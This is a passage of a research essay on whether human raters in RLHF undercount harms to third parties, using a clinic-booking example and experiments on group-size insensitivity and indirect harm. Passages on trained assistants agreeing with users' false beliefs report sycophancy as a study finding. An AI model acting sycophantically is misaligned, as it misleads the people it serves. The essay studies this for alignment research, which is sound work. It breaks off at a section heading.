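One of Royzman and Baron's scenarios also involves a medical waiting list. An official controls the database that allocates livers for transplant, and the next person in line, Mr Y, is a former alcoholic. The rules forbid the official to consider past drinking, but he decides to stop Y from getting the next liver because of it. He can lower Y's priority score by 20 points or raise everybody else's by 20, and Y loses his place either way. In another scenario, a zookeeper can stop a parasite by poisoning the animals that carry it or by poisoning the parasite with something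 that also kills animals. Five species die out in both cases. The 54 people who compared pairs of actions in eight such scenarios judged the direct action, such as lowering Y's score or poisoning the animals, worse by an average of 0.70 standard deviations.

Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, repeated the two scenarios described above in preregistered studies, because the original paper did not give the other six in full. Among 46 students in Hong Kong, the effect was 0.55 for the transplant list and 0.41 for the zoo. Among 314 Americans recruited online, it was 0.24 and 0.36. All four results were statistically significant, so the preference is real, though probably weaker than first reported. The American figures deserve more weight because that sample was larger and more similar to the people who rate AI responses.

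Many people had no preference, even with an effect of this size. The averages and their spread imply that, in the transplant case, roughly 30% of the Americans thought lowering Y's score was worse, 15% thought raising everyone else's was worse and 55% saw no difference. In the zoo case, the figures were about 43%, 17% and 40%.

Participants also compared the two actions on directness, intention, probability of harm and appearance of harm, and said whether one was more like a failure to act. Their answers tended to correlate with their moral judgements, but this doesn't show which consideration caused the preference. Most of these considerations would favour the asker in the clinic example, because the asker doesn't intend to delay anyone, the delay is uncertain, and booking an appointment doesn't look like injuring someone.

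Royzman and Baron's participants, however, compared two actions that did the same harm, whereas response B in the clinic example avoids the harm. A preference for indirect harm suggests that a rater would object less to response A than to advice on getting a particular patient's appointment cancelled. It doesn't imply that the rater would prefer A to B, because someone can consider indirect harm less wrong and still want to avoid it.

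### Which distances separate the rater from the patients?

Physical distance probably separates them, but it seems to matter little by itself. Little time separates them, since the longer waits would come within weeks or months of the asker's request. The gap in likelihood is wider, because the asker may ignore the advice or the clinic may fill the slot anyway. It is reasonable to give less weight to a harm that may not happen, as long as the reduction matches the odds. But if the 0.01 units that each patient loses already account for those odds, a rater who discounts the harm again for uncertainty would undercount it.

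The harm is also several steps removed from the rater's choice. The rater picks a response, training makes similar advice more likely, another person follows it, and a clinic then fails to fill a slot. Royzman and Baron's scenarios have no comparable chain of people and machines. If directness matters as much as their participants' answers suggest, the rater may feel very little responsibility.

Social distance is harder to assess because the asker and the patients are all strangers to the rater. If the rater treats each of them like the hundredth person on the list, with k at 0.05, each person's interests count for a sixth of their full value. The asker's gain shrinks from 1 unit to 0.17 and the patients' combined loss from 5 units to 0.83. The loss is still five times the gain, so B is still better. But a question about which response is more useful might encourage the rater to imagine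 being the asker. The gain would then count in full while the patients' loss stayed at 0.83, so A would be rated better.

This calculation uses a formula meant for gifts of money to measure harm, and it assumes that the rater adds up the losses of all 500 patients. But it shows that distance from the patients skews the rating only if the rater also feels closer to the asker than to the patients.

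## How do people weigh one person's benefit against a cost spread over many?

A rater who feels as close to the patients in the clinic example as to the asker could still choose response A if they picture one patient losing a hundredth of a unit and don't multiply that loss by 500. This is group-size insensitivity, which means caring about the members of an affected group while giving little or no weight to how many there are. Unlike the identifiable-victim effect, it doesn't depend on anyone having a name or a face.

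*One, Two, Many* (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2017) is the laboratory work closest to a rater's position. The researchers designed games in which one person's choice helps somebody at the expense of a group, and they varied the size of the group.

### One receiver, many payers

Each game has a decider, a receiver who starts with little money, and 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 payers. The decider chooses how many units of a good to provide. Every unit gives money to the receiver, the decider or both, and takes a fixed sum from each payer. That sum is the same however many payers there are, so the total cost rises with their number.

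*Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off* (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2016) reports that deciders provided significantly less with four payers than with one, but that the average hardly changed as the number of payers rose from 4 to 32. In one game, each unit gave 1 to the decider and 1 to the receiver and took 1 from every payer. With 32 payers, deciders provided 5.6 units on average, so the decider and receiver together gained 5.6 × 2 = 11.2, while the payers lost 5.6 × 32 = 179.2, or 16 times as much.

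This result alone doesn't show that people fail to consider the number of payers. A selfish decider would provide as much as possible however many payers there were. A decider who cares only about equality would stop when the receiver had as much as each payer, and that point is also the same for 4 payers and for 32. The researchers therefore included games in which only the decider gains and games in which only the receiver gains. When only the decider gains, anyone who takes less than the maximum must care about the payers to some extent. When only the receiver gains, a selfish decider has no reason to provide anything, and one who cares only about equality would stop at a predictable point. People who fit neither pattern but still provide the same amount regardless of the number of payers are insensitive to group size.

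When only the decider gained, about 40% of participants were insensitive to group size but not completely selfish. When only the receiver gained, about the same share were insensitive but neither purely selfish nor purely equality-seeking. Schumacher and colleagues estimate that about 65% were insensitive in at least one of the two settings. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the 0.63 correlation they report between the two kinds of insensitivity, because two 40% shares with that correlation would together cover only about half of the participants.

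Insensitive people were not generally unkind. Among the participants who gave the most of their own money to the receiver in simpler games, about a quarter took the maximum from the payers once the costs were large and widely spread.

### When the decider gains nothing

A rater gains nothing from either response, so the most relevant games are those in which only the receiver benefits. An earlier working paper, *Us and Them* (Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues, 2014), reports such games in detail. In Munich, 383 students played online in groups with 1, 3, 6 or 40 payers. In one game, the decider could provide up to 10 units, each of which gave the receiver one token and took one from every payer. The receiver started with 5 tokens and each payer with 15, while the decider had 15 regardless of the choice. A token was worth half a euro.

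With one payer, deciders provided about 5 units, which left the receiver and the payer with 10 tokens each. They provided an average of 3.32 units with six payers and 3.40 with 40. In the largest group, the receiver gained 3.40 tokens and the payers together lost 136. Each payer lost €1.70, more than a fifth of their starting money, so the loss was large enough for the deciders to notice. The screen also showed the deciders the group's total payoff.

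With only about 90 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest decline from 6 payers to 40. But a decider who counted every payer equally would have provided nothing in either case, at no cost to themselves.

As the group grew, each participant's choice also became less likely to take effect, which could have made people more careless or more generous. To check for this, the researchers looked at games in which deciders gave away their own money and the payers lost nothing. Giving in those games did not vary with the number of payers.

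A harder problem is that the receiver began with a third of what everyone else had. Each unit gave the receiver exactly as much as it took from one payer, so even a decider who ignored the number of payers needed another reason to provide it, and that reason was probably that the receiver had less. In the clinic example, nothing suggests that the asker is worse off than the patients, so a rater has less reason to favour the asker.

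The researchers also sorted participants by their main motive, using the games in which they gave their own money. The 32% who mostly tried to help the worst-off person provided 4.42 units with six payers and 4.61 with 40. The 61% who were mostly selfish provided 3.32 and 2.94, a fall that was not statistically significant. The remaining 8%, who mostly tried to increase the group's total, provided 5.63 units with one payer, 0.13 with six and 1.60 with 40. The figures for this 8% come from fewer than ten people per group, and in the 2017 study the participants most concerned with totals behaved like the other participants.

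Some people may refuse on principle to add up small losses. Schumacher and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of respondents thought a poor person should not lose £1, no matter how many rich people would each gain £100 as a result.

Kesternich, Kosfeld and colleagues (2013), in *Us and Them*, a draft of the same working paper, also report games in which the total cost stayed the same and only its spread changed. People were more willing to impose the cost when it was spread more thinly. Average provision rose from 5.16 units when one payer bore it alone to 6.53 when six shared it. However, the decider also gained a little in these games, and the increase was clearest among people who put the worst-off person first, who may have thought it fairer to share the loss.

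The researchers suggest that people who care about the payers can still ignore how many there are because they judge a group by imagining one typical member. It is hard to put oneself in the place of 32 people at once. The researchers think doctors may do the same, recommending an expensive but inessential treatment to an insured patient because they picture the patient clearly and the other policyholders hardly at all. They cite evidence that American doctors perform Caesarean sections more often on privately insured mothers than on uninsured ones. This is weak support, because doctors may also earn more from insured patients.

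### The group-size exponent

A single number can describe how much weight someone gives to the size of a group:

felt cost = cost per person × (number of people)^a

The power a is the group-size exponent. If a is 1, the person counts everyone in full, so harming twice as many people feels twice as bad. If a is 0, the number of people makes no difference. If a is 0.5, the felt cost rises with the square root of that number, so it takes four times as many people to double it. The table shows the felt cost when each person loses 1.

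| People affected | a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 32 | 32 | 5.7 | 1 |

In the game with 32 payers, each unit gave the decider and receiver a combined gain of 2. If a decider weighed those gains equally with the payers' felt losses, a unit would seem worth providing only if the exponent a was below 0.2, since 32^0.2 = 2. Deciders who gave extra weight to themselves or to the poor receiver could have made the same choice with a higher exponent.

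Experiments in Andreoni's *Giving gifts to groups* (2007) imply a much higher figure. They studied how a gift's value to the giver depends on the number of recipients. According to the 2014 working paper, Andreoni estimated an exponent of 0.68, which would make a gift feel about 1.6 times as valuable when twice as many people receive a given sum. In their own games, Schumacher and colleagues put the exponent close to 0 for three or more payers. They suggest that Andreoni's participants focused more on group size because each made choices for several sizes, whereas each Munich student saw only one. The Munich students were also imposing costs rather than giving gifts.

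No single exponent fits the Munich results exactly, because deciders did respond when the number of payers rose from one to three. In the researchers' model, the weight on the payers can rise with their number and then level off. The exponent is still convenient for comparing experiments, as long as nobody treats it as a fixed trait of human psychology.

### Psychophysical numbing

Psychologists had earlier found a similar pattern in judgements about deaths. Just as a light four times as intense may look only twice as bright, a death toll four times as large may seem much less than four times as bad. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) call this "psychophysical numbing" in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*. They cite a study of how people perceived the death tolls of wars, which found an exponent of 0.32, meaning that a war with nine times as many deaths seems only about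 twice as bad. When the researchers presented the same tolls as deaths per day, the exponent was 0.99, so perceived severity rose almost in proportion to the number of deaths.

If each additional death adds less to the felt loss, preventing a given number of deaths should matter less to people in a larger disaster. With an exponent of 0.5, reducing a toll from 2,000 to 1,000 lowers the felt loss by 13.1, from 44.7 to 31.6. Reducing it from 99,000 to 98,000 lowers it by only 1.6, although both reductions save 1,000 people.

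Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested this prediction with 162 students, who judged whether to send a water-purification plane to Rwandan refugee camps. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive wherever it went. On a scale from 0 to 8, students rated its benefit at 6.46 for camps of 11,000 people and 4.54 for camps of 250,000. They chose to send the plane 93% of the time when the camp was small and 59% of the time when it was large. These figures exclude students who wrongly believed the plane would save more people in a small camp.

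In another experiment, 165 students said how many lives a medical treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. About 65% set a higher number for diseases that killed more people. Among these students, the median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease with 15,000 annual deaths and 100,000 for one with 290,000. Another 28% gave the same answer for every disease, and their median was 100. When the students later saw how many lives each treatment would save and ranked the treatments side by side, numbing was much less common.

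All the participants were students making hypothetical choices, and the results may partly reflect a preference for solving a large share of a problem, which Jenni and Loewenstein also found. The experiments are better evidence that people can overlook totals than for any particular exponent. They also concern the number of people at risk, not the number made worse off for someone else's benefit.

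### Does concern fall as numbers rise?

"Compassion fade" is a stronger claim, that help for a group decreases as the group grows, which would put the exponent below 0. In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues argue that the decline can begin with the second victim. They asked 208 Swedish students how much of 70 kronor they would give to one poor child or to two. The average was 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for two. When 168 students gave real money, the averages were 24.5 and 21.5, a difference that was significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction.

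In a third experiment, 107 students each considered one, two and eight children, and their average real donations were 24.9, 23.4 and 21.3 kronor. Activity in the cheek muscles that people use to smile was strongest when the students saw a single child. The researchers took this as a sign that positive feelings decline as the number of children rises.

The decline disappeared when the children belonged to one family. In an experiment with 131 students and imaginary money, the average donation was 31.8 kronor for a single child, 20.0 for eight unrelated children, and 32.1 for eight children from the same family. This fits the idea that people respond to one mental picture. It also means the way a request describes a group can matter more than its size.

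The meta-analysis *Helping one or helping many* supports compassion fade on average. It links the fade to how good people expect to feel about helping and how much difference they think they will make, but not to empathy. Neither explanation easily applies to a rater who decides whether to accept a harm. Larger replications of the single-victim effect found no reliable difference between one child and eight, which suggests an exponent near 0 rather than a negative one.

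There is also evidence that people help larger groups more when they can compare them with smaller ones. Meier (2023), in *Compassion for all*, points out that the meta-analysis excluded studies in which participants compared groups of different sizes. In an experiment he describes, people who judged the options separately would give no more to save 200 polar bears than to save 100, while people who saw both options would give twice as much for 200. In the terms used above, the change in presentation raised the exponent from 0 to 1. Meier also reports that Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, reversed the usual preference for one identified victim over several unidentified ones by showing both appeals together.

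Meier's own data come from more than 60,000 appeals on GoFundMe, a crowdfunding site where visitors see many appeals at once. After he adjusted for the type and description of the appeal, those with more people in the main picture raised at least as much money as those with fewer. The number of people in a picture often differs from the number who need help, and such adjustments can miss other differences between appeals. Still, the data cover real donations on a large scale and show no sign of compassion fade.

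### Votes in groups of 4 and 200

Mollerstrom, Strulov-Shlain and Taubinsky (2021), in *Preferences for Giving Versus Preferences for Redistribution*, seem at first to show that people's concern doesn't weaken in large groups. They recruited 1,600 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and placed them in groups of 4 or 200. Half of each group would be rich, with 350 cents, and half poor, with 10 cents. Participants decided what they would do if they were rich, and real payments depended on their choices.

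In one set of choices, participants voted on whether every rich player should give up 80, 100 or 120 cents so that every poor player would receive 100. On average, 50.9% of votes in small groups and 48.9% in large groups were in favour, a difference that was not statistically significant.

But a yes vote would help two poor players in a small group and 100 in a large one, at the same cost to the voter. Anyone who counted everyone affected and thought the transfer did more good than harm had a much stronger reason to support it in the large group. The equal votes therefore fit number neglect, and Mollerstrom and colleagues likewise infer that participants gave no extra weight to group size. The vote can't show whether people neglect large groups of payers in particular, because there were always as many payers as recipients.

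A second set of choices is closer to the case of a cost spread over many people, although here it was a benefit that was spread. Participants could give up some of their own money to create 100 cents for the poor players to share equally. With two poor players, each would get 50 cents, and with 100, each would get one cent. Participants chose to give 33.4% of the time in small groups and 15.1% in large ones, although the recipients' total gain was identical. With an exponent of 1, the two gifts would feel equally valuable, but with 0.5, the smaller group's gift would feel about seven times as valuable. Participants still gave more often when giving was cheaper, so they were not simply treating one cent as nothing.

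### Is this firmer than the evidence on identified victims?

The evidence for group-size insensitivity is stronger. Two separate teams found it in games with real money, and one team used paid online workers, who resemble raters more than students do. It is also consistent with many of the experiments that failed to find a preference for a single victim.

The main weakness is that the same team ran both sets of games with many payers. Mollerstrom's participants voted on transfers or gave their own money, and none of them chose to help one person at the expense of a crowd. People lost money in all the games, and they may react differently to other losses, such as a longer wait for a doctor.

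People's exponents also varied widely, from about 0 to almost 1, depending on whether they saw one group or several and whether they read about deaths per war or deaths per day. An exponent from one experiment therefore poorly predicts what a rater would do, unless the number of people affected is presented to the rater in a similar way.

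## Why would these findings apply to raters, and would it be a bias?

In the experiments on identified victims, distance and group size, participants gave away money, judged disasters or took tokens from strangers. None compared two pieces of advice written for somebody else. Several steps separate the participants' behaviour from an AI assistant's, and the case for a bias in ratings depends on all of these steps.

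### The argument in six premises

1. Some responses benefit the asker but cost third parties more in total than the asker gains.
2. When raters compare such a response with a more considerate one, they give the third parties' loss less weight than its total size.
3. Most raters err in the same direction, so pooling their votes doesn't cancel the error.
4. The reward model learns the slant, and training makes the favoured kind of response more common.
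5. Nothing else in the assistant's training removes the slant.
6. Ratings should reflect the total loss to third parties.

If premises 1 to 5 are true, assistants will give this kind of advice more often than they would if raters counted everyone. Calling that a bias also requires premise 6, which is a moral claim.

Some responses certainly harm others more than they help the asker, though it is hard to say how common they are. Many requests, such as one to fix a spreadsheet formula, affect nobody else. Antibiotics are a more serious case than the clinic. A doctor who prescribes them just in case protects one patient but contributes slightly to the spread of resistant bacteria, which will harm other people later. According to the review *Understanding the complexities of antibiotic prescribing behaviour in acute hospitals*, doctors consider resistance but generally see it as a distant problem,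 except for specialists in infectious disease and microbiology. A similar conflict arises when someone asks an AI assistant how to talk a reluctant doctor into prescribing antibiotics.

The claim that nothing else in training removes the slant is the hardest for outsiders to check, because companies disclose little about how they combine ratings with written principles and AI judges. The written principles could counteract the slant.

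### Four ways to lose sight of the patients

A vote for response A, the advice to book several clinics and cancel late, could come from four quite different raters.

One rater picks A because the company asked which response is more useful, and A is more useful to the asker. If the company asked whether A is fair to other patients, this rater would say no.

Another rater never notices the patients. Neither response has to mention them, and the rater would need to know something about how clinics fill cancelled slots to see the problem. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues similarly object that crowdworkers who rate harm may not know the research on harms from language models, and so can't use it in their judgements. Even people who could learn of a harm may not try to, as some donors didn't when they had to click a button to see how their choice would affect a child.

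A third rater realises that other patients will wait longer but gives each of them less weight than he gives the asker, because they are distant or unidentified. The evidence for this is mixed. Names and faces seem to matter little, while social closeness matters a good deal.

The last rater cares about the patients but pictures only one of them losing a hundredth of a unit, and doesn't add up the losses across all of them. This explanation has the best experimental support of the psychological ones, from the games in which deciders took as much from 32 payers as from four.

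These explanations predict different reactions when somebody changes the task:

| Why the patients' loss goes missing | What should change the vote | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| The question covers only the asker | Asking which response is better for everyone affected | Mentioning the loss but still asking which response is more useful |
| The rater doesn't notice the loss | Adding a sentence that says other patients will wait longer | Increasing the number of patients without mentioning them |
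| The rater discounts distant people | Making the patients feel closer, or adding many more of them | A bare reminder that other patients exist |
| The rater ignores how many there are | Making each patient's loss much larger | Changing the stated number from 500 to 5,000 |

If votes stay the same when the number of patients rises, raters may be ignoring numbers, but they may also be thinking only of the asker or may not have noticed the patients. To rule out the other two explanations, a researcher would first have to ask raters about everyone affected and state what each patient loses, and only then vary the number.

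### The clinic example in numbers

Response A gives the asker 1 unit more than B and costs each of 500 patients 0.01 units. With a group-size exponent of a, the advantage that a rater feels A to have is

felt advantage of A = 1 − 0.01 × 500^a

To turn this into votes, suppose that one unit of felt advantage equals one point of difference in the reward model's scores. The formula that links scores to choices then gives these results:

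| Exponent a | Felt loss to the patients | Felt advantage of A | Share of votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full counting) | 5 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 0.74 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 68% |
| 0 (number ignored) | 0.01 | 0.99 | 73% |

The percentages depend on that assumption. If a unit were worth only half a point, A would get 12% of votes under full counting and 62% if number were ignored. The tipping point would stay the same, because the choice flips when 500^a equals 100, which gives a = ln 100 / ln 500, or about 0.74.

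Andreoni's estimate for gifts, 0.68, is just below the exponent needed to favour B, and the estimate from the games with many payers, close to 0, is far below it. But people who read about wars as deaths per day had an exponent of 0.99, which would easily favour B. To choose B, a rater doesn't have to be perfectly sensitive to the number of people affected, only more sensitive than people were in the experiments most like this one.

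The task gets harder when the same total loss is spread over more patients. If 50 patients shared the 5 units, the tipping point would be 0.59. With 50,000 patients it would be 0.85, so a rater would have to come close to full counting to notice that A does more harm than good.

Distance alone can also lead a rater to choose A, if each patient counts for less than a fifth as much as the asker. Milder discounting for distance and milder number neglect can together have the same effect. A rater with an exponent of 0.8 feels a loss of 1.44 and chooses B. A rater who gives each patient half weight feels a loss of 2.5 and also chooses B. A rater with both tendencies feels a loss of only 0.72 and chooses A.

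Votes on this one pair can't reveal the cause, because raters who never noticed the patients would choose A 73.1% of the time, and raters who noticed them but ignored how many there were would choose it 72.9% of the time.

### Why more raters would not help

Raters get tired, misread responses and click the wrong button. Some of these mistakes favour response A and others favour response B, so they tend to cancel out as votes accumulate, but an error that most raters share does not.

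Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out the algebra for a different suspected error, in which stressful working conditions change what raters prefer. Let p₀ be the share of votes that a response would get without the error, f the fraction of ratings affected, and δ the change in those ratings. The observed share is then

p = p₀ + f × δ

If the error affects a fifth of ratings and makes each of them 15 percentage points more likely to favour a response, that response gains 3 percentage points overall. This gain doesn't depend on the number of ratings, and it occurs even when raters judge independently.

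Raters who share an employer, instructions and working conditions may also resemble each other. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation makes a shared error harder to measure but doesn't change its average size. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present all this as a hypothesis, and nobody has measured the error they describe in a real system.

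In the clinic example, suppose 80% of raters ignore the number of patients and 20% count everyone. A then gets 59% of the votes on average. A sample of 100 votes would usually put A's share within 10 points of that figure, and a sample of 10,000 within one point. Collecting more votes would not bring the result closer to the 1.8% that A would get if every rater counted everyone.

Training then widens the gap. If A gets 59% of the votes, its score is about 0.35 higher than B's. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and the penalty for drifting from that model has a weight, β, of 0.1. The trained assistant then gives A 97% of the time. Even a rise from 50% to 53% of the votes would make it give A 77% of the time.

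But training also amplifies good judgement. In the games where the decider gained nothing, only about 40% of participants were clearly insensitive to group size. If 40% of raters ignored the number and the rest counted everyone, A would get only 30% of the votes and the trained assistant would almost never recommend it. A wins only if more than about 68% of raters ignore the number. So number neglect alone can't support the argument unless it is more common among raters than it was in those games. The argument is more plausible if we include the raters who never noticed the patients and those who were answering a question about the asker.

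In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this for assistants that agree with users' false beliefs. In their idealised model, training makes a behaviour more common when it is overrepresented among the highest-reward responses. If the assistant almost never shows the behaviour before this training, there is little to amplify.

Responses can win a majority of votes and still score lower, because lopsided comparisons count for more. Suppose a request has several possible selfish responses, which put the asker first, and 60% of raters prefer them to considerate ones in nine comparisons out of ten. In the tenth, the selfishness is blatant and only 2% prefer the selfish response. The selfish responses then score slightly lower on average, despite winning nine comparisons. Raters' disgust at obvious selfishness could therefore offset their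 tolerance of the subtle kind.

Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. They scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. For roughly 30–40% of prompts, agreement scored higher on average. When they selected the highest-scoring of several responses, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. This supports the claim that training passes on a slant in either direction, but it isn't evidence about how raters treat third parties.

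Some evidence from real ratings also suggests that raters' errors don't just cancel out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistency among raters leaned in particular directions in two datasets. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many raters have no settled preference to express and make up an answer on the spot from cues in the task. If so, a rater may give absent patients no fixed weight, and that weight could depend largely on how the question is worded.

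### Do the experiments carry over?

In many of the experiments, people had to weigh their own money against someone else's. Raters earn the same whichever response they choose, so they might be fairer. But Schumacher and colleagues found the same pattern when the people deciding had nothing to gain. They suggest that "unaffected third parties" such as politicians, judges and voters may also lean towards policies that benefit a few at the expense of many.

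Participants in Schumacher and colleagues' Munich experiment even had a reason to imagine being on the losing side, because roles were assigned at random after everyone had chosen, and 40 of the 42 places in the largest groups belonged to payers. The students still took as much from 40 payers as from six. Raters may also side with the asker when they gain nothing from it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may prefer a response that feels supportive or spares the user embarrassment, even if the rater doesn't share the user's belief.

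A better objection is that the asker is anonymous too, which defeats any version of the argument that relies on identified victims. But the asker still has an advantage over third parties, because the request is on the screen in the asker's own words. The rater has to think about what the asker wants in order to judge either response, and the task doesn't require thinking about anyone else.

Seeing two responses together may help raters notice the harm to the patients. Next to the suggestion to join a cancellation list, A's advice to hold several appointments could look greedy, even to a rater who would have missed the problem in A alone. The comparison should help most with raters who don't notice the patients' loss. It should help less with raters who ignore numbers, because neither response gives the number of patients. People who respond better to group size when they see several groups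 together are shown each group's size.

### Biased raters or a badly designed task?

A rater who is asked which response is more useful and picks A has followed instructions. Even without such instructions, loyalty to one person can be hard to distinguish from neglect of others. In *Rule of rescue or the good of the many?*, Kohn, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2011) asked 684 American intensive-care doctors and 438 nurses whether the last free bed should go to a gravely ill patient with little chance of survival or to a dead or dying patient whose organs could help others if kept viable.

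About 46% of doctors and 33% of nurses chose the gravely ill patient. Whether the organ recipients would gain 5 or 30 years of life had only small and inconsistent effects on these choices. The most common reason the clinicians gave was a strong obligation to an identifiable living patient, so what looks like insensitivity to the total years gained may reflect a sense of duty. A rater may likewise think an assistant owes loyalty to the person it is helping.

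Whether such a rater has made a mistake depends on what the ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three purposes, which it calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under the extension model, raters apply the company's own judgement to cases it has no time to decide itself. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, whose researchers at OpenAI wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off when choosing raters. On this view, ignoring the patients is an error only if the company wanted raters to count them. A company that asks only about usefulness has no grounds for complaint. If it also defines harmlessness to include harm to other people, as OpenAI did, a rater who overlooks the longer waits has arguably misapplied the definition, and the company can overrule the vote.

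Raters can instead supply evidence that the company lacks, which may be about facts, such as whether cancelling late makes other patients wait. Missing this is a mistake, just like missing a wrong dose. The remedy is to find people who know, perhaps clinic staff or patients who have spent months on a waiting list. Coyne notes that people in the relevant situation are often best able to foresee how a decision will harm them.

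The ratings may instead be evidence of what the community believes. If most people disregard tiny losses to strangers, raters who do the same report public opinion correctly. But if the raters hadn't thought of the patients, and the public would object to A once it knew about them, the raters misreport public opinion.

Under the authority model, raters are like a small legislature with standing to decide questions that have no independently correct answer, so giving the patients little weight isn't a factual mistake. But Coyne argues that raters have this standing only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the company agrees to be bound by their decisions. Ordinary contractors don't meet those conditions, so a company can't justify response A by saying its raters voted for it. He warns that companies may appear to shift responsibility onto raters while keeping most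 of the control.

Many instructions don't make clear which of these jobs the rater has. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that this leaves raters unsure whether to follow company policy, their own conscience or community standards. In the clinic example, some raters might then judge what is best for the asker and others what is best for everyone, and the pooled score would measure neither.

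The clinic example contains two questions, which Coyne's criteria assign to different people. Raters with relevant knowledge should answer the factual question of how much longer the patients will wait. Reasonable people disagree about whether the asker's gain justifies that wait, so the company or a representative body should decide. It is fair to call raters biased if they are asked to consider everyone and still undercount the harm to the patients. If the company asks them only about the asker, the task design is at fault, but the assistant learns to recommend A in both cases.

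### Must many small losses outweigh one larger gain?

Counting every harm in full is not the only defensible moral standard. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) starts from two common judgements. Many people would save a large number of others from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. Many would also save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. It defends a principle that fits both judgements, under which lesser claims add up only if they are serious enough to be relevant to the greater one.

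A rater who holds such a view might disregard the patients on purpose, especially if the asker could be seriously ill. The vote would look just like number neglect, but a different case could distinguish the two motives. If each patient stood to lose 0.3 units, enough to be relevant, a rater who follows Voorhoeve's principle should choose A when there are two patients and B when there are 500. A rater who ignores numbers would choose A both times, because 0.3 is less than 1.

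The philosopher Derek Parfit raised an objection to views on which small losses should not be added up, and the blog post *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) presents it as decisive. Suppose we followed a rule of always giving one person an extra year of life rather than giving any number of others an extra minute each. If a million people each took a turn at receiving the year, each would gain one year but give up almost a million minutes, or about 1.9 years, so everyone would be worse off.

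Repetition has the same effect at the clinic. If all 501 people on the waiting list ask the assistant and follow response A, each gains 1 unit from their own extra bookings and loses 0.01 units to each of the other 500, for a net loss of 4 units. We no longer have to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, because the same people experience both. This calculation assumes that the effects stay the same size as more people join in, but the gain would probably shrink, since they can't all get ahead of one another.

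A defender of Voorhoeve's principle could reasonably reply that it applies to the whole series of choices, in which each person faces a substantial loss. But that reply concedes that the choices should be judged together, and the same is true of an AI assistant's advice. A rater sees only one conversation, but the assistant gives similar advice to many people, so its developer has to judge the advice as a policy.

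### Should rules protect third parties instead?

A company could accept all this and still want raters to judge only how useful a response is to the asker. Separate rules would then stop the assistant from helping when doing so would harm others too much.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for something like this division. OpenAI writes that benefiting humanity is its own goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Instead, the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, sets firm rules against such things as breaking the law and contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm. Within those limits, the assistant should help. In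 one of OpenAI's examples, the assistant should answer a request for a tobacco company's business plan without demanding an ethical justification.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. This comparison also starts with service to the client and adds limits to protect everyone else.

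The arrangement has practical advantages. Raters can judge whether advice is useful much more easily than they can guess how a clinic fills its cancelled slots. The public can read and dispute a written rule, which it can't do with thousands of private votes. Clinics also have their own ways to protect patients, such as charging for late cancellations.

Its weakness is that rules protect people only from harms someone has foreseen and considered serious enough to forbid. Response A breaks no obvious law and injures nobody directly, so OpenAI's firm rules, as the company summarises them, would probably allow it. Builders have safety codes because regulators worked out which shortcuts endanger the neighbours, but nobody has written such a code for booking appointments. OpenAI concedes that explicit rules may never cover everything that matters about a model's behaviour.

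Leaving the patients out of the ratings isn't neutral either. Coyne points out that any single reward signal implicitly weights different values, and here the patients' weight would be zero. A rule added later would have to work against whatever the model had learned from the ratings.

OpenAI's concern about imposing morality on users is also weaker in the clinic example than in the tobacco one. Lecturing a would-be tobacco seller obstructs the request, whereas suggesting a cancellation list still helps the asker to be seen sooner, though perhaps not as soon as multiple bookings would. The asker remains free to ask about booking several clinics.

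## What do actual ratings and trained models show?

A direct test of the hypothesis would be simple to design. Researchers would show raters pairs of responses like A and B and check whether their votes change with how many third parties lose out, how distant those people are, or how much the raters know about them. No published experiment appears to have done this, though AI companies may have run one privately.

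Even research on assistants and people other than the user mostly does not examine whether ratings undercount harm to those people. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies published since 2022. They counted outsiders as involved if they also used the assistant, or if their information or behaviour became part of its operation, for example when it picked up a visitor's speech. The 500 patients in the clinic example would not qualify, because the assistant knows nothing about them. The review also excluded work only about training models, so it could have missed an experiment on ratings.

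The remaining evidence is indirect. It covers how people rate harmful requests and advice about their own quarrels, and what trained models do when a user wants something that is bad for someone else.

### Which harms do raters take seriously?

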